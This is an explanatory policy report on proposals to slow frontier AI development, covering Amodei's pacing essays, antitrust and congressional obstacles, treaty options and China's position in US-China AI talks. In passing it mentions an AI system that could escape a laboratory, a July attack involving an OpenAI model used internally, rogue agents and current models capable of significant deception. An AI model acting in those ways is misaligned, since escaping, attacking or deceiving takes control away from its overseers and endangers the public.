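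Anthropic committed to this step at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But Musk qualified his support by adding that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a system from the public would not help if it escaped from a laboratory, or if a company used it privately to build a stronger one.

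The promise of employee-like access has also proved hard to keep. According to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by December both companies had let evaluators in but had not shown them everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need government help, since some of these agreements could be illegal. Amodei thinks the companies can do this before China joins, provided that the US government tightens controls on chip exports and the companies guard their models better against theft. His third step is coordination with China.

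On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they began training it, when they first used it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

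Amodei also proposed two direct limits on speed. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build its successor, and an agency could extend it. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on compute, but he gave no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

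Anthropic is testing weaker versions of these rules on itself. It has moved the start of its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January, and will delay it further if its security and alignment work is not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making the next generation more capable. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Reuters noted that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

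### Self-interest, self-regulation and half-measures

Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown designed jointly by the leading companies might keep them ahead of the others, with Anthropic in first place.

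Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. On the morning Amodei announced the training delay, the price rose about 8%, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost the company much.

Amodei's proposals for legislation are harder to explain as self-interest. They would let regulators block Anthropic's models while exempting smaller competitors. Under them, states could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei also conceded much of Karpf's argument when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

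Other critics think the plan is far too weak. The blogger thezvi supports most of it but doubts that regulators could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, made a similar complaint about the July petition. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean hacking, while many signatories privately meant human extinction. He also saw little use for security measures or oversight once a superintelligence was improving itself.

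Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The same blogger wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer matters for diplomacy because, if his objection is mainly about China, a verifiable agreement would remove it. But if he thinks the benefits of AI justify continuing anyway, Anthropic might oppose a pause even if China were certain to observe it.

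### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law gives companies a reason to hesitate before agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

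The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. An article in Lawfare treats a coordinated pause as the most serious case. Companies that share a testing method can still compete, but in a pause they would agree to hold back their most valuable products.

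Anyone who sued over a slowdown would have to show that the companies had agreed to it, and similar public statements by executives are not necessarily an agreement. The law also gives competitors some protection when they jointly ask the government for regulation. But Altman answered Amodei's essay within a day by promising to adopt the same kind of evaluators. A court might well be more suspicious of a similar exchange between two rivals about delaying their models.

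The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also impose the same limit on every company by law, so that they would not need to agree among themselves.

### Congress before the midterms

In September the decision whether to act lay largely with Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, who controls which bills reach the House floor. He said companies could slow down if they wanted to, but he rejected an emergency moratorium and invited their leaders to a meeting to "figure out what the right balance is", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. ABC Color's *Líder del Congreso de EEUU rechaza freno a la IA* (2026) reported that he told another interviewer meaningful regulation was necessary, as long as it did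 not smother innovation. By the end of the month he hoped that any guardrails would be "voluntary".

Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", according to Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. As minority leader, he cannot schedule a vote, and the House was about to leave Washington until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards.

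Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told Amodei that his plan did not go "nearly far enough" and called for a pause on self-improving AI. In late September he announced a bill, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) identifies as the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, a new agency would have its own auditors in every frontier laboratory, and developers who disabled safeguards or kill switches could face criminal penalties.

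Khanna also wants a verifiable treaty with China on the same subject, and thinks Beijing has even more to fear from losing control because it governs a more closed society. But he and Amodei mean different things by self-improvement. Khanna means AI that trains itself without people, which he said nobody can build yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Amodei is worried about AI doing a growing share of researchers' work, which he says is already happening. A ban in Khanna's narrow sense might change nothing at Anthropic as long as people stayed involved, but one broad enough to cover the work Amodei describes could stop routine work at every frontier company.

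Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the furthest-reaching bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The bill also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or help design weapons of mass destruction. Amodei thinks current models are already capable of significant deception, so this clause might cover products people use today. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, preferred "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

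Republican critics of the industry mostly want rules that don't slow AI development. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who leads the group Humans First, asked for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Some Republican lawmakers have gone further. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley and a Democratic colleague proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI before deployment. In July of that year the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. The vote showed that Republicans will defy the industry over state laws, but it did not test whether they would accept a limit on development.

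### What the midterms changed

On 3 November Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to the Associated Press count in Franzen (2026), *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 House members.

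The industry's donors had spent heavily, mostly on the losing side. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans. Brockman helps to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, although OpenAI had endorsed the July petition. Public First, a rival group with ties to Anthropic, supported stricter rules. Both groups backed some winning candidates in the primaries.

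Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, so the result should not be read as a vote for limits on superintelligence. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that the Iran war and its domestic effects mattered more, but that the party's association with "runaway AI" had not helped.

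Voters approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a sceptical reading from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that 21 were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The measures could still slow AI more than anything Congress has done. Goldman Sachs warned of short-term moratoria that might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. These restrictions don't bind China or require companies to make AI safer. Companies can also build data centres abroad, as Google is doing in Malaysia.

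From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees, so they can subpoena documents and testimony from companies without Trump's consent. Their House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report serious incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Democrats can also block a bill that would override state AI laws, so California and New York can keep regulating frontier models.

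New federal limits will be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's provisional figures, Democrats would be 4 votes short of ending debate in the Senate, and 11 senators and 29 representatives short of overriding a veto. The National Law Review says bipartisan measures, including the AI Kill Switch Act, have a better chance. Supporters could also attach limits to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto.

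### Four legal routes to an agreement

The new Congress can affect an international agreement only if a president negotiates one, and its power then depends on the agreement's legal form.

| Form | Approval in the United States | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators voting | The president, or 34 senators if all 100 vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | The president, either house, or usually 41 senators by refusing to end debate |
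| Executive agreement | The president alone, using powers from the Constitution or existing law | The president; courts or Congress can obstruct its domestic effect |
| Political commitment, not legally binding | The president alone | The president; Congress can refuse money or new laws to carry it out |

The treaty that Khanna wants would be the hardest limit to pass, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate. Senators approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 they rejected a ban on nuclear tests, which got only 48 votes. If Democrats do hold 56 seats, an AI treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

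Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, before or after the president concludes it. It did this in 1972 for the interim agreement with the Soviet Union that capped nuclear missile launchers. This route suits limits on AI development because the same law could give the government power to enforce them against companies. The law would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign it.

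A president can use an executive agreement to bind the United States under international law without any vote, as Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016. But an executive agreement gives a president little new power over companies at home, so he might not be able to legally enforce a promise to China that American laboratories would stop training larger models. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also requires a treaty or further legislation for militarily significant limits on American armaments. Lawyers would probably argue over whether a frontier model counts as an armament.

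A political commitment, such as Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, is the easiest kind of agreement to make and to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on such commitments, and Trump left it three years later without asking Congress.

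## What does China want from talks on advanced AI?

China would have to accept the terms of any agreement, whatever legal form an American president chose for it. Chinese leaders often talk about AI governance. They want AI to stay under human control, poorer countries to share in its benefits, the United Nations to have a leading role and Washington to stop restricting technology sales. Their main public proposals do not include a limit on how capable AI may become.

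### What Beijing has asked for

The best guide to China's official position is Xi's speech on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for governments to keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He did not define control or propose that anyone stop building a particular kind of system.

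In the sentence after the one on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not mention chips, but Fortune (2026) linked the complaint to American-led restrictions that have kept some of the world's most advanced technology out of China. The Foreign Ministry had been blunter in April, when it told Washington to "stop technological coercion", according to CGTN (2026).

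Chinese scholars explain more openly how chips and safety are connected. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of whether both sides are sincere about AI talks. It also argues that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" instead of fair market access. Washington had by then approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but it wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Beijing therefore wants to buy chips without American conditions.

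Xi presents access to AI as a matter of fairness between rich and poor countries. He warned of "new historical injustice" if the gap widened, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson had told reporters in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The argument is partly generous, but it also serves China, itself a major AI power, because any principle that entitles a country like Kenya to advanced AI also entitles China to it.

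The United Nations matters to Beijing for similar reasons. Xi wants a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", with an important role for the UN. Developing countries, which China courts, make up a majority of UN members. If the framework required consensus, China could also block any rule it disliked, though so could the United States.

### What China's initiatives commit anyone to

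China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The text in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends building more clean power, networks and data centres, agreeing on common standards for computing power, creating an international open-source community, and helping developing countries. For safety, it favours risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. No other government signed the plan, and its recommendations are not binding, even on China.

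The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed at the same time, does rest on a treaty, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

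A country that joins agrees to take part in that work. None of those functions would limit the size of training runs, provide for laboratory inspections or require members to report accidents. The organisation also seems to have no authority over armies. *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, a Kazakh report from Zakon.kz, describes the draft agreement as concerning the safe development of AI exclusively for civilian purposes.

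Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries were among the first to sign the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States was not among them. Membership had grown to 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson then said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

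Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators credited Beijing with forming AI partnerships with 28 nations at the Shanghai conference, according to Asia Times. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization* counts China among the 29 founders, so the 28 nations were most likely China's co-signatories to the treaty rather than partners in separate deals with obligations of their own.

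Xi's most specific promises are about aid. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. Anyone can check whether China keeps these promises. They do nothing to limit superintelligence, but they may win support for China's views on who should write the rules for AI.

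Western specialists disagree about how far that will go. DigiChina, a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy, collected comments on the speech in its *Forum*. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was sceptical. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, which have not been very successful, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed out that most of the world has no frontier laboratory and might well welcome protection against exclusion.

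### The reaction to the American slowdown call

In his September essay, Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and continued limits on what it could buy. He warned that America and every other country would be in serious danger if China took the lead. The next day Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

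On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* adds that the ministry wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive". Guo rejected Amodei's terms but did not address his central claim that AI was advancing faster than researchers could make it safe.

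In a separate dispute, American security agencies alleged that Chinese developers were making "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegation groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The two disputes arose within days of each other, and in both the United States coupled its concern about AI with a demand that China forgo something.

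Chinese writers had seen the same pattern in June, when the US government's order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared that order to Cold War tactics. Washington cited security, but the order sorted people by nationality, so to a reader in Beijing the security rationale must have looked like a pretext for exclusion.

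### Why "pacing" can sound like "stay behind"

A country that is behind in AI has a reason to distrust an equal slowdown. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries agree to halve their rate of progress. The technical gap would stay the same size, but Chinese developers would need a year instead of six months to reach the level the Americans had when the agreement began, and the Americans would have advanced further by then.

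How much this matters depends on how far China trails the United States, and estimates differ. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". In March the best American model scored just 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on Arena, a benchmark based on user preferences. But in May Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". Fudan University, which collected these estimates, also noted that private investment in AI was about 23 times larger in the United States. That could widen the gap again, and it gives China a reason to be wary of any deal that preserved the present order.

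Amodei's plan would begin with coordination among companies in democracies, not an equal slowdown, while the US government tightened chip controls to protect those companies' lead. Global Times had already argued in July that Washington no longer hoped to defeat China in one blow and was trying to stretch its "window of advantage" for as long as possible. An American call for more time while China got fewer chips fitted that theory closely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute.

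The objection is weaker against other kinds of limit. If both countries had to stop at the level the best American models had already reached, Chinese developers could continue until they caught up, provided they had enough chips. Such a ceiling might favour the country behind. Beijing has publicly attacked the American version of pacing, but it has not said publicly how its negotiators would respond to a ceiling that China had a realistic chance of reaching.

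### The range of Chinese views

Some of China's most eminent scientists share the fears of their Western colleagues. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal Science with Hinton and Bengio, warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI.

The concern has also spread among foreign policy experts. During Trump's visit in May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The essay, summarised in the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards effective rules. It cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example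 of how fast the risks were growing. Such essays are not government policy, but they influence the debate around it.

Scholars who take part in unofficial talks with Americans tend to ask for less. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of these talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. In the centre's collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian worries that, in a crisis, one country could mistake another's technical malfunction for a deliberate attack. She recommends better communication about incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Elsewhere she has called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic".

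Sun Chenghao, her colleague, would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to identify which uses are too dangerous. He also denies that he wants a "G2", an arrangement in which Beijing and Washington decide for everyone else. That denial matters in Chinese diplomacy because a private bargain with Washington would be hard to reconcile with Xi's promises to the Global South.

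Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and on methods for testing models, but only if they are reciprocal. She thinks China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States had designed alone. This could be a serious problem for Amodei's plan, in which American companies and their democratic partners settle the standards before China joins. The problem would be smaller if the two governments wrote the tests together.

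Officials concerned with growth approach AI differently. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's greatest advantage was having more factories and more uses for AI, and "was never about building the largest model". He expected the companies that install AI in industry to earn more than those that develop the models. Zhu was not arguing for limits, but if he is right, a cap on the most powerful models would do less economic harm to China than to the United States, where investors have backed a handful of frontier companies.

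China's security services also see AI as a danger to the Communist Party. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg. He wants China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks. Some commentators expect little from talks with Washington. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, predicted before the September summit that it would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology.

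### What Chinese rules require of frontier developers

China regulates AI services more tightly than the US government does, but its rules mostly apply when a service is offered to the public. Its main regulation on generative AI has been in force since August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI services to people in China must use lawful training data and keep prohibited content out of the answers. If a service could sway public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulation exempts companies and research institutes that develop a system without offering it to the Chinese public.

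That exemption is important for superintelligence because a developer could use an unreleased model to build its successor without approval under this regulation. OpenAI was using the main model in the July attack only internally, and the regulation would not cover a similar model in a Chinese laboratory. Rules about public answers can protect the Party from embarrassment and users from some harms, but they do not restrict recursive self-improvement.

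Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum, agrees that China concentrates on the safety of applications and places only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that applications are built on. She says this is partly because, while Chinese models lagged, decision makers considered the dangers of the strongest systems distant and gave them little priority. Now that Chinese developers are close to the frontier, officials talk about safety more.

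Schaefer takes Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response as a sign that China will tighten regulation, most likely through more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. But Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI. A company can't recall a model's parameters once it has published them, so testing before release would matter more for Chinese companies that publish their models than for American companies that keep their best models on their own servers.

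### Sincere concern or a way to get chips?

There is decent evidence that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI, and not only about chips. In January 2026, Xi raised loss of control at a closed study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, while discussing future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's forum that his July speech was his first known mention of the danger for AI in particular. He gave it days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so he was not reacting to that news. The Party also has an obvious motive to fear AI it can't control, because it tolerates no rival centre of power.

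Those who suspect a bargaining tactic can point to the same speech, in which Xi moved straight from human control to his complaint about national security. Lu adds that as Chinese models improve, leaders have more commercial reason to show foreign governments and customers that they have the same concerns. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

Beijing's response to the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips is some evidence against the idea that safety talk is mainly a way to get chips. Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, yet Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis in late May. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own". The Fudan analysis puts more of the blame on American conditions, and also mentions the growth of China's own chip industry. On either account,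 Beijing did not simply accept whatever terms were offered, though it might still use safety talks to get better ones.

Arcesati raises a third possibility, which seems at least as likely as the other two. Chinese leaders may be sincere about control but mean something different by it. "Controllable" has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to stretch the meaning of human control to include preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the leadership worries about misalignment as Western researchers understand it. If it doesn't, Beijing might willingly cooperate against hackers and terrorists but see little point in slowing AI self-improvement.

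More speeches will not show whether Beijing is sincere, because a calculating government would give them too. Beijing would provide better evidence if it placed a burden on its own developers and got nothing from Washington in return. A rule on models that laboratories use only internally would be good evidence, since few foreigners would notice it and no customer would reward it. A substantial increase in spending on alignment research would also be good evidence.

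Media reports have suggested that China may restrict the release of its open-source models. Such restrictions would be harder to interpret, because officials might want either to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals or to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. A ban that applied only to models that failed a safety test, both in China and abroad, would suggest concern about the models themselves, while a ban that applied only to foreign users would look much more like an export control.

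Washington could also learn something by offering a safety measure unrelated to chips, such as a joint exercise in telling a malfunctioning agent from an attack. If China accepted, that would somewhat weaken the bargaining theory. If it demanded chips first, that would strengthen the theory only modestly, because a weaker party may link two subjects to improve its bargaining position while caring about both. Reports over the incident channel would be better evidence of China's motives, because a government that admitted to an accident in one of its own laboratories would embarrass itself in front of its main rival and get no chips in return.

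## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Since Trump returned to office, both governments have announced in writing that they will hold a regular dialogue on AI and open the incident channel. Bessent has described two further understandings, one on exchanging methods for testing models and one on keeping people involved in military decisions, but neither appears in the texts China published after the autumn summits. The two governments had already promised, in Biden's last months as president, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments requires anyone to slow AI development.

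Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries that governments issue after a meeting. Each government writes its own and chooses what to leave out, so a promise that both governments publish is firmer than one that only one official has described.

### Geneva and the nuclear promise

The two countries' foreign ministers agreed in April 2024 to set up talks on AI, and delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

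Afterwards the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese had objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no shared project, so officials had little to work on between meetings. Biden's administration also had only eight months left.

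The nuclear promise came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House wrote that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Geneva delegations are not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions, so their talks probably contributed little to the promise. It also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide. But Washington had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to any nuclear talks, and it did get a specific statement that both governments published.

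### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation when they met in Busan in 2025, but did not agree on official talks until May 2026, in Beijing. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed "constructive exchanges" and a dialogue between the two governments, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. After later meetings, too, Bessent has supplied the details and Beijing has confirmed only the general idea.

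The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side of the trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI and gives no details. But China's Commerce Ministry counted the session as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to World Journal.

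Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024, but trade negotiators run them now. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, have their leaders' attention and can make a deal. But neither specializes in AI safety, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about escaped AI agents. The same week, Bessent announced that the two governments would extend their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The arrangement also makes it easy for Beijing to bring up chips, which it already regards as part of the same subject.

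After the New York session, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols on the main risks, including rogue agents as well as non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. In May he had spoken only of keeping models from non-state actors, so loss of control is now on the American agenda along with misuse. The Hugging Face attack in July is the most likely reason for the change. But Bessent insisted that OpenAI's management was responsible for that attack and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. This is awkward for the incident channel, because Beijing would expect the US government, not OpenAI, to explain an attack from American computers.

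Four days later, at the White House, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths rather than guard against each other. He wanted them to continue the dialogue, prevent people from misusing AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's readout. Trump said, according to the same readout, that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

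In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (superintelligence), as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The White House also announced a channel for "SI incidents" but did not define an incident. Xinhua's eight-point summary, which covers the dialogue and the channel in its seventh point, closely matches this but uses "artificial intelligence" instead of "SI".

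Xinhua added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

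### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the countries "have agreed" on the incident channel, but only that he expected these exchanges. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

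Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's readout, Xi addresses AI safety in one sentence, asking the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. The readout also has Trump listing "super intelligence" with farm goods and energy as a field for more cooperation. The two governments also agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship. The readout does not mention military AI, testing, the dialogue or the incident channel.

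The American account comes mainly from interviews, because the White House had not published one when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared that day. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least at a minimum level. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

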